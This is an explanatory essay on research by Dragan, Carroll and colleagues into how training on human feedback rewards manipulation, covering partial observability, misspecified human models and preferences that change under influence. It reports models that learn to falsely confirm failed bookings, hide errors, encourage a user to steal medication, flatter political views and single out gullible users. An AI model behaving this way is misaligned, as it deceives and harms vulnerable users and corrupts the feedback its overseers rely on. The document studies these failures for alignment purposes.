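# Treating human feedback as manipulable: Anca Dragan and Micah Carroll's argument and research advice

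## Why human feedback is evidence and not ground truth

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on people's reactions, such as a choice between two answers or a click on a thumbs-up button. Anca Dragan and Micah Carroll, AI safety researchers from UC Berkeley, argue that these reactions are evidence about what people want and cannot also be the standard of success. Rewarding a system for approval rewards anything that produces approval, and deceiving or manipulating the person is sometimes the easiest way to get it. A researcher who wants a system to do what people want therefore has to ask how the feedback came about and what else could have produced it.

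Dragan came to the problem from robotics, where she tried to work out people's goals from watching what they did. FAR.AI, the organization behind the Alignment Workshop, lists her on its undated profile page *Anca Dragan* as director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and associate professor at Berkeley. Carroll is on leave from his Berkeley PhD and works on OpenAI's safety team, according to MATS's *Micah Carroll*, a profile from a training program for AI safety researchers. Both set out the argument in workshop talks. (FAR.AI posted the transcripts of Dragan's 2023 and 2024 talks under each other's titles, which is worth knowing before looking them up.)

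The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model produces two answers to the same request, and a person, the rater, picks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. They then adjust the language model, by trial and error, until its outputs score well on the reward model. Fitting the reward model also requires an assumption about how people's wants produce their choices, which is easy to overlook because it usually sits inside a loss function. Dragan calls this assumption the human model.

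### From approval to influence

In *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) said that she and other roboticists used to assume that a reward function "falls from the sky" and the robot maximizes it. She thinks that in the problem we actually face, the reward function is in the person's head, and the system observes only what people do and say. Even an explicit instruction is only evidence of what the person wants. One of her old worries was a robot told to clean up a room that contains a beautiful house of cards. Taken literally, the instruction includes clearing away the cards, which would horrify the person who gave it.

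People also give feedback when they are poorly placed to judge. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, said that she might prefer a convincing answer about neuroscience to a factual one, because she does not know the facts. Someone who wants to overcome an addiction may still, in the moment, approve a reply that feeds it. The reward model gives high scores to whatever raters approved, whether or not their judgment was sound, and reinforcement learning then makes the high-scoring behavior more common.

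In Dragan's main examples, she asks an assistant to book a table at a restaurant that is full. The assistant might hack the booking system and replace somebody else's name with hers. She sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up, though she would have objected had she known about the hack. Or the assistant might not mention that the restaurant is full and instead persuade her that she wants to eat somewhere else. She gets a table there and again gives a thumbs-up. She approves in the first case because she cannot see what the assistant did, and in the second because her wishes changed under pressure from it. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes the general incentive to get positive feedback "by any means necessary" and reports an experiment in which language models trained on simulated users' approval acted on that incentive.

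The harm depends on how good the system is at finding such routes. In another of Dragan's 2024 examples, a coding model gets good feedback when its changes to a codebase go live. Reviewers miss subtle faults, so the reward model comes to score changes that go live higher than changes that do what people want. This does little harm while humans check every change. But once the coding model has wider permissions, say to run AI experiments, the highest-scoring change may be one that plants a vulnerability the model can use to push later changes without review.

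That last step needs a system that can pursue a goal coherently in situations unlike its training. Dragan called this a crux, and said that without it "I think we're okay". In October 2024 she also thought the consequences were still small, because systems could not yet do very much. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 Google DeepMind was building monitors into the agents it deploys internally, so the condition about permissions is no longer hypothetical. The restaurant cases need a much less capable system, because a false confirmation can be rewarded during training itself, and even a fairly weak optimizer can find it by chance.

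Dragan said that "our feedback sucks", and she puts this problem before the one that discussions of alignment often begin with, which is whose values a system should follow when people want different things. She also puts it before the problem that people's wants change and AI may help change them. Even one person with one fixed wish can give feedback that points away from it. She cited work by researchers at Berkeley, Anthropic and elsewhere who used tasks where they knew the true reward. After RLHF, human evaluators thought the system had improved, but its actual performance was worse.

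### What ratings of an unseen booking imply

The standard human model goes by several names, Bradley-Terry and Boltzmann rationality among them. It treats people as noisily rational: they usually choose what they value more, and they slip more often when the options are close. If r(A) is the value of answer A to the rater, then

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal value, the formula gives a 50% chance that a person chooses A. If A's value is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%. Many versions multiply the difference by a constant for how consistent the rater is, which is set to 1 here. To fit a reward model, engineers use the formula in reverse and infer the difference in value by taking the natural logarithm of the odds with which people chose A over B.

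In an invented example, an assistant is asked to book a table at a restaurant that is full. One answer admits this and the other says the table is booked. The raters see only the messages, and 80% of them prefer the false confirmation. Odds of 4 to 1 give a difference of ln 4, or about 1.39, so the fitted reward model scores the lie 1.39 above the truth. Training then pushes the assistant toward the lie whenever a restaurant is full. The arithmetic is correct, but the human model wrongly assumes that the raters were comparing outcomes when they were comparing messages.

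*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024), which Dragan co-wrote, analyzes the general case of this failure, in which a rater sees only part of what the AI did (partial observability). The rater forms a belief about what happened from what is visible, then chooses based on expected value under that belief. If engineers fit the standard formula, which assumes that the rater saw everything, the trained system maximizes how good its behavior looks.

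In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics software and the rater sees only the log. If raters aren't suspicious enough of a silent log, the optimal behavior under RLHF is to suppress error messages. In simulation, the switch to suppressing them happened exactly where the theory predicted. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the rater overestimates the system by more than before and its apparent score goes up. They also describe an opposite fault, overjustification, in which the system gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating it, like a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a system that is optimal under RLHF but not truly optimal must show at least one of these faults compared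 with a truly optimal system that scores lower under RLHF.

What would a better human model infer from the same 80%? Suppose that raters who read "your table is booked" think it true with probability 0.9. Their choice then sets a weighted average against the honest refusal. With the value of the refusal fixed at zero,

0.9 × r(real booking) + 0.1 × r(false confirmation) = 1.39

This is one equation with two unknowns, so the engineers need a fact from outside these ratings. For example, people who have already eaten at their table might prefer a real booking to an honest refusal 88% of the time, which would make a real booking worth about 2 and the false confirmation roughly −4.1. The engineers could then learn from the same ratings that the lie is much worse than the truth. But the ratings fit just as well if a real booking is worth only 1, which would make the false confirmation worth +4.9,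 absurdly better than an actual table.

Even with unlimited comparisons and an exactly correct human model, feedback determines the values of outcomes only up to a constant and up to any difference that cancels out in the raters' beliefs. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity. (Formally, it is the set of return functions that some reward function can generate and that the matrix of the rater's beliefs maps to zero.) Some settings have no ambiguity, but the software example does, and a system trained with the correct human model could still learn to hide its errors there. In a small test, Lang and colleagues gave the learner a simulated rater's beliefs. Standard RLHF found the best behavior in none of four configurations. The version that modeled partial observability found it in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck.

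### How accurate the human model has to be

The 0.9 in the restaurant example was a guess. If raters instead believe the confirmation with probability 0.7, the lie and the truth score about the same, and at 0.6 the lie scores higher again. Nobody will ever have a perfect model of how people judge, so the consequences of such errors matter a lot.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and found that wrongly treating them as noisily rational harmed reward inference far more than the biases themselves did. For instance, a shortsighted person may head for a nearby reward because a distant one is beyond their planning horizon. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the distant reward is not worth much more than the nearby one.

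In her 2023 talk, Dragan made two theoretical claims. The first is that a tiny error in a human model can ruin the learned reward if it is in the wrong place. The second is that, under an assumption she considers not too unreasonable, a better human model guarantees a better reward model. Both results come from *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022). They are narrower than they sound in a short talk, because they concern demonstrations, where a learner watches someone act and infers the goal, and not comparisons between two answers.

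With continuous actions, Hong and colleagues can construct a worst case for any data set and any assumed human model, in which a person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but the inferred reward is still very wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The construction is adversarial because it distorts the person's behavior at precisely the actions in the data. In their illustration, the learner sees a single action, and the imagined person favors a very narrow range of options around it by a factor of a billion, but only if the true reward parameter is close to zero. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

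The positive result assumes that the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate never makes them switch to vanilla. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the person's real behavior and the model of that behavior, where c measures how strongly the assumption holds. The paper also gives a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption, and Dragan told the workshop that it is probably not true of people, "but almost". In experiments on small grid worlds and a moon-landing game, smaller errors in the human model went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. One experiment used real demonstrations from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash.

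This result doesn't carry over directly to RLHF, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine one correct reward, and that assumption can fail when raters see only part of what happened. For cases where no ambiguity remains, Lang and colleagues prove a similar result for comparisons, that small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to small errors in the inferred values. The constant in that bound can be large, though. In the restaurant case, with a real booking worth 2, changing the assumed belief from 0.90 to 0.91 moves the score of the false confirmation by about 0.7. Better human models therefore seem a sensible bet for RLHF, with some theoretical support, but nobody has shown that every improvement in the human model improves the reward.

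In 2023, Dragan advised researchers to improve their models of humans, though she said her own years of trying had brought only "a little bit of progress". She hoped to speed this up by using what large AI models have learned about human behavior. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling what raters expect about the few features that matter to them, since nobody holds beliefs about the entire state of a computer. They also suggest mixing cheap ratings of partial evidence with expensive ratings of the full record, or letting raters question the system about what it did.

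She also recommends that a system keep a full distribution over possible rewards instead of settling on one best estimate. A little persuasion helps in teaching, and raters approve of it, but a reward model trained only on small amounts has no basis for scoring large amounts highly. Similarly, people like a few emojis, but a badly trained model may put them everywhere. Keeping uncertainty about the reward guards against this kind of extrapolation.

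Uncertainty does not correct systematic bias, as Dragan said in the same answer, and the restaurant example illustrates this. After a thousand ratings, a learner with proper error bars would estimate the lie's advantage over the truth at 1.39, plus or minus 0.16. Ten thousand ratings would narrow the range around the same wrong number. Uncertainty could help here only if the learner were also uncertain about its model of the raters, and so gave some weight to the possibility that they never saw the booking system. This extends Dragan's advice, and the ambiguity that Lang and colleagues describe would still limit how much it could help.

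### Asking the model instead

Dragan agrees that a capable language model already has a good idea of what people want, which many people raise as an objection to this argument. A decade ago she worried that a robot would not know that the house of cards mattered, but Google's Gemini gets this right. She now worries that nobody has a reliable way to make that knowledge the training target, which still comes from human feedback.

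In 2024 Dragan called asking the model instead of relying on human feedback "really promising", but she gave an example of a problem with it. She asked a model whether, if making people's lives better were hard and costly, it would do something that merely made them think they were happy. When she asked for a yes or no with an explanation, the model said no, because the happiness would be fake. When she asked for only a yes or no, it said yes. If a model's answers depend on how the question is worded, anything a developer trains on those answers will depend on the wording too.

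That complaint was about the models of 2024 and may apply less to current ones. Developers have meanwhile moved partway toward the objection's position by writing down how a system should behave, in documents with names like "constitution" or "model spec". Human raters can follow such a document, or another language model can use it to do the rating instead. Developers can also train on the principles more directly. Shah and Farquhar list work at Google DeepMind that uses synthetic documents, meaning texts generated for the purpose, to instill positive principles in frontier models. They give no figures for how well this works or how far it could replace ratings.

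Written principles answer part of Dragan's case. Somebody decided on a rule like "Never report a booking that did not go through" at leisure, with the relevant facts in view, and a charming reply cannot change it. This helps with raters who are rushed, flattered or craving something. It helps much less with what raters cannot see, because an AI rater that reads only the final message can apply the rule no better than a person can. Training will also raise the scores an AI rater gives by whatever means work, so the incentive Carroll described remains when an AI does the rating.

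The remaining hope is to use AI to help raters judge work they could not check alone, which researchers call scalable or amplified oversight. Dragan expected this to help a lot but doubted that it would be perfect. Shah and Farquhar report a fact-checking result consistent with her doubt. Giving human raters evidence gathered by an AI helped a lot, but adding the AI's reasoning and stated confidence could lead them to trust it too much, and their overall accuracy fell.

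## How to test whether a feedback signal rewards manipulation

A model with an incentive to manipulate people may not learn to do so in training. It may never try a manipulative reply, or its earlier safety training may prevent it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do learn it, using simulated users. Carroll presented this experiment in his talk. To run the same test on their own feedback, other developers could take a model that behaves well, train it on approval until approval stops rising, and have a separate judge check whether it still behaves well.

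### The training loop

Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the opening situations, and another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct simulated the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10 as they would. In one of the four environments, GPT-4o-mini simulated the users instead, because Llama was not realistic enough.

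Real products mostly collect an occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The simulated users were very bad at giving such sparse feedback, so the researchers ranked the conversations by rating instead. They labeled the top sixteenth thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and trained only on those.

RLHF as usually practiced needs two answers to the same request, but thumbs arrive one at a time. The researchers therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that works with single labels and needs no separate reward model. For each labeled reply, let r be the logarithm of how many times likelier the current model is to give that reply than a frozen reference copy. Leaving aside a weight for each kind of label, KTO then pushes up these values:

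thumbs-up reply: σ(β(r − z))

thumbs-down reply: σ(β(z − r))

Here σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−x), the same one as in the standard human model. The term z measures how far the model has drifted from the reference copy on average, and β, which was 0.1 in these runs, sets how sharply the value responds. Replies that earned a thumbs-up become more likely and replies that earned a thumbs-down less likely, but each further shift counts for less because the curve flattens at both ends. (The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described people as judging gains and losses from a reference point in a similar way.)

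The updated model then has a new batch of conversations, and the cycle repeats until the average rating levels off. The researchers examined the highest-rated version because a developer tracking user satisfaction would probably choose it.

GPT-4o-mini scored the transcripts for harm, deception and similar faults. It could see things that the simulated users could not, such as a failed booking. Tests for manipulation need a judge with this extra information because the users' ratings may themselves be a result of manipulation.

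### What the models learned

There were about 128,000 opening situations across 28 sub-environments in four broad environments. No run used the same opening twice, so a model could not score well by memorizing replies.

More than half of the conversation openings were therapy talk, in which a user describes a problem such as gambling, anger or theft and the model replies once. Gameable users, who can be led by harmful means to give positive feedback, approved of replies that endorsed what they were tempted to do. In one example, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever, described it as borrowing against her future winnings, and advised her to watch the inventory closely so that nobody would notice.

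In booking assistance, the model tries to reserve a flight, hotel, table or event ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to rate the model badly if it mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, to cast doubt on whether the user should book at all, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened. These cases resemble the restaurant cases in Dragan's talk, except that nobody wrote the deceptive replies in advance.

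In the action advice scenario, users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as trying online bingo despite worries about gambling. After the model replied, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely the user was to go ahead, and the simulation used that probability to draw the outcome at random. Users who went ahead had a good time and rated the rest of the conversation accordingly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risky action. In the political questions scenario, users with liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right views asked for the model's opinion. The model was already sycophantic before training, flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and after training it endorsed even their most extreme positions.

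The original model had behaved well almost all the time, except in some action-advice replies. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. This surprised the researchers, because their method can only reinforce what the model happens to say and has no clever way to search for better-rated replies. An earlier version of the experiment used an algorithm that trained the model to copy the best-rated conversations and ignored the worst. It produced similar results, but more slowly and less reliably. The researchers also repeated the training on Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and these safety-trained models also learned harmful ways of getting approval. All of these models are much weaker than the assistants of late 2026, so the replication is weak evidence about whether current safety training would prevent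 this behavior for longer.

Some of what the models learned carried over to situations outside their training. For example, a model trained only on action advice consistently lied about bookings.

The researchers' own prompts encouraged some of this behavior. Their instructions for the simulated booking customers included the sentence "The user doesn't like errors." They told the assistant that the user would not know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it, though they also told it not to give ticket details that hadn't come from a successful call. They instructed the simulated political users to prefer answers that matched their ideology. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often real users reward lies or flattery, but it shows that when they do, a simple training method can teach a model to exploit this despite its earlier safety training.

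Williams and colleagues accept most of this. They call two of their setups unrealistic, the action-advice one because risky choices reliably turn out well and the booking one because the tool always fails. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how common it would be. When a reader of their blog post, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, asked whether "can lead" meant "reliably does", one of the team replied that manipulation emerged reliably in their scenarios, which suggested that it could happen with real feedback too.

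### Why rarity does not protect users

In the results above, every user is assumed to be gameable. That is reasonable for bookings, because no user can see the failed call. But many people with a drinking problem would rather hear a hard truth than an excuse to drink, and might rate the excuse badly. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed the two kinds of user in therapy conversations and reduced the gameable share to as little as 2%. The model learned to give harmful replies to that 2% and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else.

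The model could distinguish users by a short profile that came with each conversation, imitating the memory feature of a commercial assistant. The researchers wrote two almost identical profiles of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. In one, he is open to hearing how his anger affects others, and the model encouraged him to look into its causes. In the other, he believes the chatbot's advice is infallible, and the same model told him that his staff and family were weak and incompetent and that he needed to assert his dominance.

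Some invented numbers show why a small share is enough. Suppose that 98% of users give honest advice an average score of 0.8 and validation 0.2, while the other 2% give honest advice 0.2 and validation 0.9. The model's average score under three ways of behaving is then:

| Behavior | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 | 0.788 |
| Validates everyone | 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.214 |
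| Validates only gameable users | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.802 |

Targeting beats honesty by 0.7 times the gameable share of users, so it keeps an advantage however few gameable users there are, provided the model can recognize them. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would see it rise by 0.014 and probably be pleased.

Training could pick up even an advantage of 0.014, because the researchers' published algorithm ranks all conversations together and trains on the extremes, which would magnify it. If 10,000 users with these scores all receive honest advice, the 200 gameable ones give the lowest ratings. The bottom sixteenth contains 625 conversations, so gameable users would supply 32% of the thumbs-down examples despite being 2% of the population. Any validating reply to a gameable user would rank at the top. Real ratings are noisier, which would weaken the effect.

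The blog post argues that a language model can learn to manipulate gameable users if it sees enough examples of them, even if they are a small proportion of all users. Similarly, a model can learn to talk about Paris without 5% of its training text being about Paris. In the team's runs, gameable users received about as much harmful advice when they were rare as when they were common. By this reasoning, a product with many users is more exposed to this problem than a product with few, even if the proportion of gameable users is the same.

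All of this depends on the model recognizing the gameable users. An obvious objection is that the researchers made that easy, because they had asked Claude to give these users traits implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. When asked at the workshop how he determined who was gameable, Carroll said the team had set it up through the character traits.

In an appendix, Williams and colleagues replaced those traits with other cues. In one version, the two kinds of user differed only in their favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behavior faster than it had with the gullible profiles. The researchers suggest that being told a user is gullible may make a model more careful at first. In another version, users had no profiles and their opening messages differed only subtly. The model struggled to tell the two kinds of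 user apart from one message but managed it after a second exchange. When even the opening messages were identical, the model could distinguish users only by their responses during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

These variations resolve the worry about the word "gullible", but half of the users in them were gameable, so the model needs much less evidence to guess that a user is gameable. With the invented scores, validating a user has the higher expected score once the model is more than about 46% sure that the user is gameable. If half of all users are gameable, it maximizes its expected score by validating even someone it knows nothing about. If only 2% are, it needs a sign that is at least 42 times as common among gameable users as among others. A detailed memory might well contain such a sign,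 but a single ambiguous message probably wouldn't. The rarity of gameable users therefore offers some protection when the model knows little about the person, and Williams and colleagues expect the 75% and 20% figures to change with the share of gameable users.

Their conversations also had only one or two replies from the model. Some researchers expect manipulation to be worst when a system optimizes over long interactions, so the team tried up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with the short runs. They blame their optimizer and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. That is plausible, but these runs don't support it.

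The same caution applies to any developer who runs this test and finds no manipulation. The feedback may not reward manipulation, or the model may never have tried the kind the feedback rewards. An easy additional check is to write an honest and a manipulative reply to the same message and see which one the feedback favors.

### Whether real people give such feedback

Williams and colleagues did not test their models on real users, which they say would have been very costly and ethically difficult. They point instead to a 2024 paper by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports that RLHF led models to mislead human raters on factual and coding questions, which is the kind of result Dragan cited. These raters judged the work from outside, as paid annotators do. A model usually knows nothing about the particular annotator who will judge it, so it can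 exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. Williams and colleagues therefore think the result understates what could happen with users, about whom an assistant may know a great deal. However, the stakes were lower for the raters, and being fooled by a wrong answer about code differs from rewarding a chatbot for encouraging an addiction.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, provides more direct evidence about users. The researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 by what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values.

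Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In these the assistant might confirm a user's delusion that the government is plotting against them. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Where beliefs were at risk, the assistant mostly agreed too readily with the user's existing views and seldom made things up, which resembles the therapy talk more than the false booking confirmations.

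About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. That is less than the 2% in the experiment, and a vulnerable person isn't necessarily gameable. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have roughly 300,000 a day with severely vulnerable users. If the number of examples matters more than the proportion, as the blog post argues, a large provider would have plenty.

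Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations on which Claude.ai users had submitted feedback. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This held for beliefs, value judgments and actions. So real people sometimes approve of the kind of reply that Williams and colleagues worried about. The comparison is observational, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The approval may also be less mistaken than it looks. Sharma and colleagues allow that it could reflect a robust desire to defer, and someone who wants a message to an ex-partner written for them has a reason to be satisfied when they get one.

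Some of these people changed their minds after acting. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that the assistant drafted or coached, often to partners or family members, and many said they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft arrived would have counted as a success in the data, but asking the users again a week later might have corrected it. Later ratings would probably help less with false beliefs, because most users who had acted on a distorted belief still held it.

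The same study also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that developers had explicitly trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. On a set of synthetic prompts, it sometimes gave the higher score to the response with greater disempowerment potential. This test is close to the low-effort check described above, and it bears more directly on training than thumbs ratings do, because training aims to raise the reward model's scores.

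People's continued use of a system can also be a misleading sign of satisfaction. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) presented work by the AI Security Institute with nearly 100,000 participants. In the parts that followed people over time, participants sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

Ratings show what people approve of, but what a model would learn from them also depends on how much weight they get beside other training signals and on whether the model ever produces the replies that would exploit them. Williams and colleagues note, as circumstantial evidence, that the best-known cases up to 2024 of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do seriously harmful things occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They thought one company's training for engagement could have produced the replies in one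 of these cases, but nobody outside the company could check what the same chatbot would have said without that training.

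## How to model preferences that change and can be influenced

Even a developer who could read a person's wishes perfectly would have to decide which wishes to serve, because people change their minds, and an AI system they talk to every day can help change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. Both instructions are clear and sincere, but the assistant can't follow both.

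In a second version of the story, a developer has trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health turned out to satisfy her more than encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her. She ends up eating badly and is content. Her final approval accurately reflects what she now wants, but the Alice who made the rule would be horrified.

Carroll had already faced this problem in recommender systems, which choose posts or videos for people. In 2022 he, Dragan and two colleagues simulated users whose tastes shifted in response to recommendations. They inferred those tastes from the users' histories and judged the recommender by the preferences users would have had without it. The 2024 paper describes that approach and seven others in the same mathematical terms.

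### Rewards that depend on who is judging

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process. It has states of the world, actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the highest expected total over some number of steps, H, called the horizon. Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, lets the reward function change too. It consists of:

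- S, the possible states of the world
- A, the actions open to the AI
- Θ, a set of reward parameters, where each θ stands for a "cognitive state" of the person, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world to s′ and the person to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that the person in cognitive state θ would give to that step

Any θ can be used to score any step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, Alice can have a view today about what the assistant should do when she has a craving next month.

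Carroll and colleagues argue that a programmer who treats Alice's mood as one more fact about the world, and keeps a single reward function, must still decide which of her changing preferences to use to score each step. Using the preferences she has at that step is one option, but that choice is contestable.

They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. To define influence, they compare a policy with the inaction policy, in which the AI does nothing. A policy influences the person if

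P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | policy) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | inaction)

An AI influences a person if the person's reward function is likely to develop differently than it would have without the AI. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the person. The AI doesn't need to intend or represent this influence, because side effects count. The influence also doesn't have to be harmful, since any good teacher influences students in this sense.

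### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing him the content makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his original self. At each step, the original Bob rates showing the content at −100 and doing nothing at +10. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he rates showing the content at +100 and doing nothing at −100.

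Suppose that the Bob who lives through each step scores it, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. The first showing costs 100 and each later one earns 100, so showing the content at all H steps earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

Inaction earns 10H over H steps. It earns more than influence over two steps (20 to 0), but influence earns more over three (100 to 30), and its lead grows as the number of steps increases. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks has roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

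If the AI judges every outcome by Bob's initial preferences, it leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, an AI with the same objective keeps him one, and would pull him back if he drifted away. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, because a locked-in Bob would keep expressing the same ones.

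If Bob's final preferences are used to score everything, converting him scores higher than not converting him even over a single step, 100 to 10. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this final-reward objective, because raters judge an answer after it may already have persuaded them. The resemblance depends on simplifying assumptions, but it offers one explanation of why RLHF produces flattery. Finally, a developer could keep real-time scoring and allow only policies that let Bob's preferences develop as they would have anyway, which in this example rules out everything except inaction.

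If the original Bob scored the first showing at far worse than −100, this would only delay the point at which influencing him gives a higher total score. Even at minus a million, that point would come after a little over 11,000 steps. He could prevent this by making his objection grow with the horizon, but then the converted Bob would be entitled to raise his own scores in response, and the escalation would never end.

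A second story with the same numbers makes a stronger case that the mathematics can't settle whether an AI should influence someone. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energized she wants the AI to nudge her even at those times. Someone may well want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but no rule based only on the scores and transitions can recommend both. A fuller description might distinguish the cases, for example by recording whether the AI made false claims. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant in practice.

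### Eight answers to the same question

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each based on a different view of whose evaluation should count. In the table, Bob starts as his original self.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converted, from three steps | Rewards making people easier to please |
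| Final reward | The person at the end | Converted | Ignores what the person wanted before |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Left alone | Locks in early views and can still reward influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Left alone | Gives up on helping people do better than that, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with influence forbidden | Left alone | Often permits little beyond inaction |
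| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Misses later costs and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, picked as correct | Depends on the pick | The pick may be wrong, and it can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |

Judging an AI by someone's initial preferences can reward it for changing them, because acting on those preferences may put the person in circumstances that change them, and the new preferences don't count. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he would not pursue it without encouragement. Judged by that ambition, the AI should encourage him. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and would score each step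 at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it still acts on his original ambition.

### Why no planning horizon is safe

In Bob's case, real-time reward causes trouble only when the AI plans at least three steps ahead. Some researchers have therefore suggested keeping systems shortsighted, so that they gain nothing from changing people. Clickbait is the standard counterexample. In an invented example, a trusting reader scores ordinary news at 5 and clickbait at 8, and a reader disillusioned by clickbait scores everything at 1. A recommender that looks one step ahead always serves clickbait to a trusting reader. One that looks two steps ahead serves news, because news followed by clickbait totals 5 + 8 = 13, while starting with clickbait totals 8 + 1 = 9. If it replans at every step, it keeps serving news. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for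 this reason.

Longer horizons also make other kinds of influence worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove this for real-time reward in a simplified setting, where the person has two possible cognitive states, changes are predictable, and the influenced person can't change back. If the influenced person's long-run average score is higher by a fixed margin than anything achievable without influence, then every optimal policy influences them once the horizon is long enough, because the repeated gain eventually outweighs any one-time loss. Longer plans also leave room for methods that take many steps, such as building a habit. Engineers who lengthened the horizon to get rid of clickbait might therefore end up rewarding addiction. That example is hypothetical, and Carroll and colleagues say it is an open question whether real recommenders learn such strategies.

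The UK AI Security Institute's companionship study, which Gausen presented, followed real people long enough to see some of their preferences change. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk briefly with an AI every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, by adjusting its internal activity. The warmest version joked, professed emotions and tried to build a relationship with the user, while the coldest was formal and avoided these behaviors.

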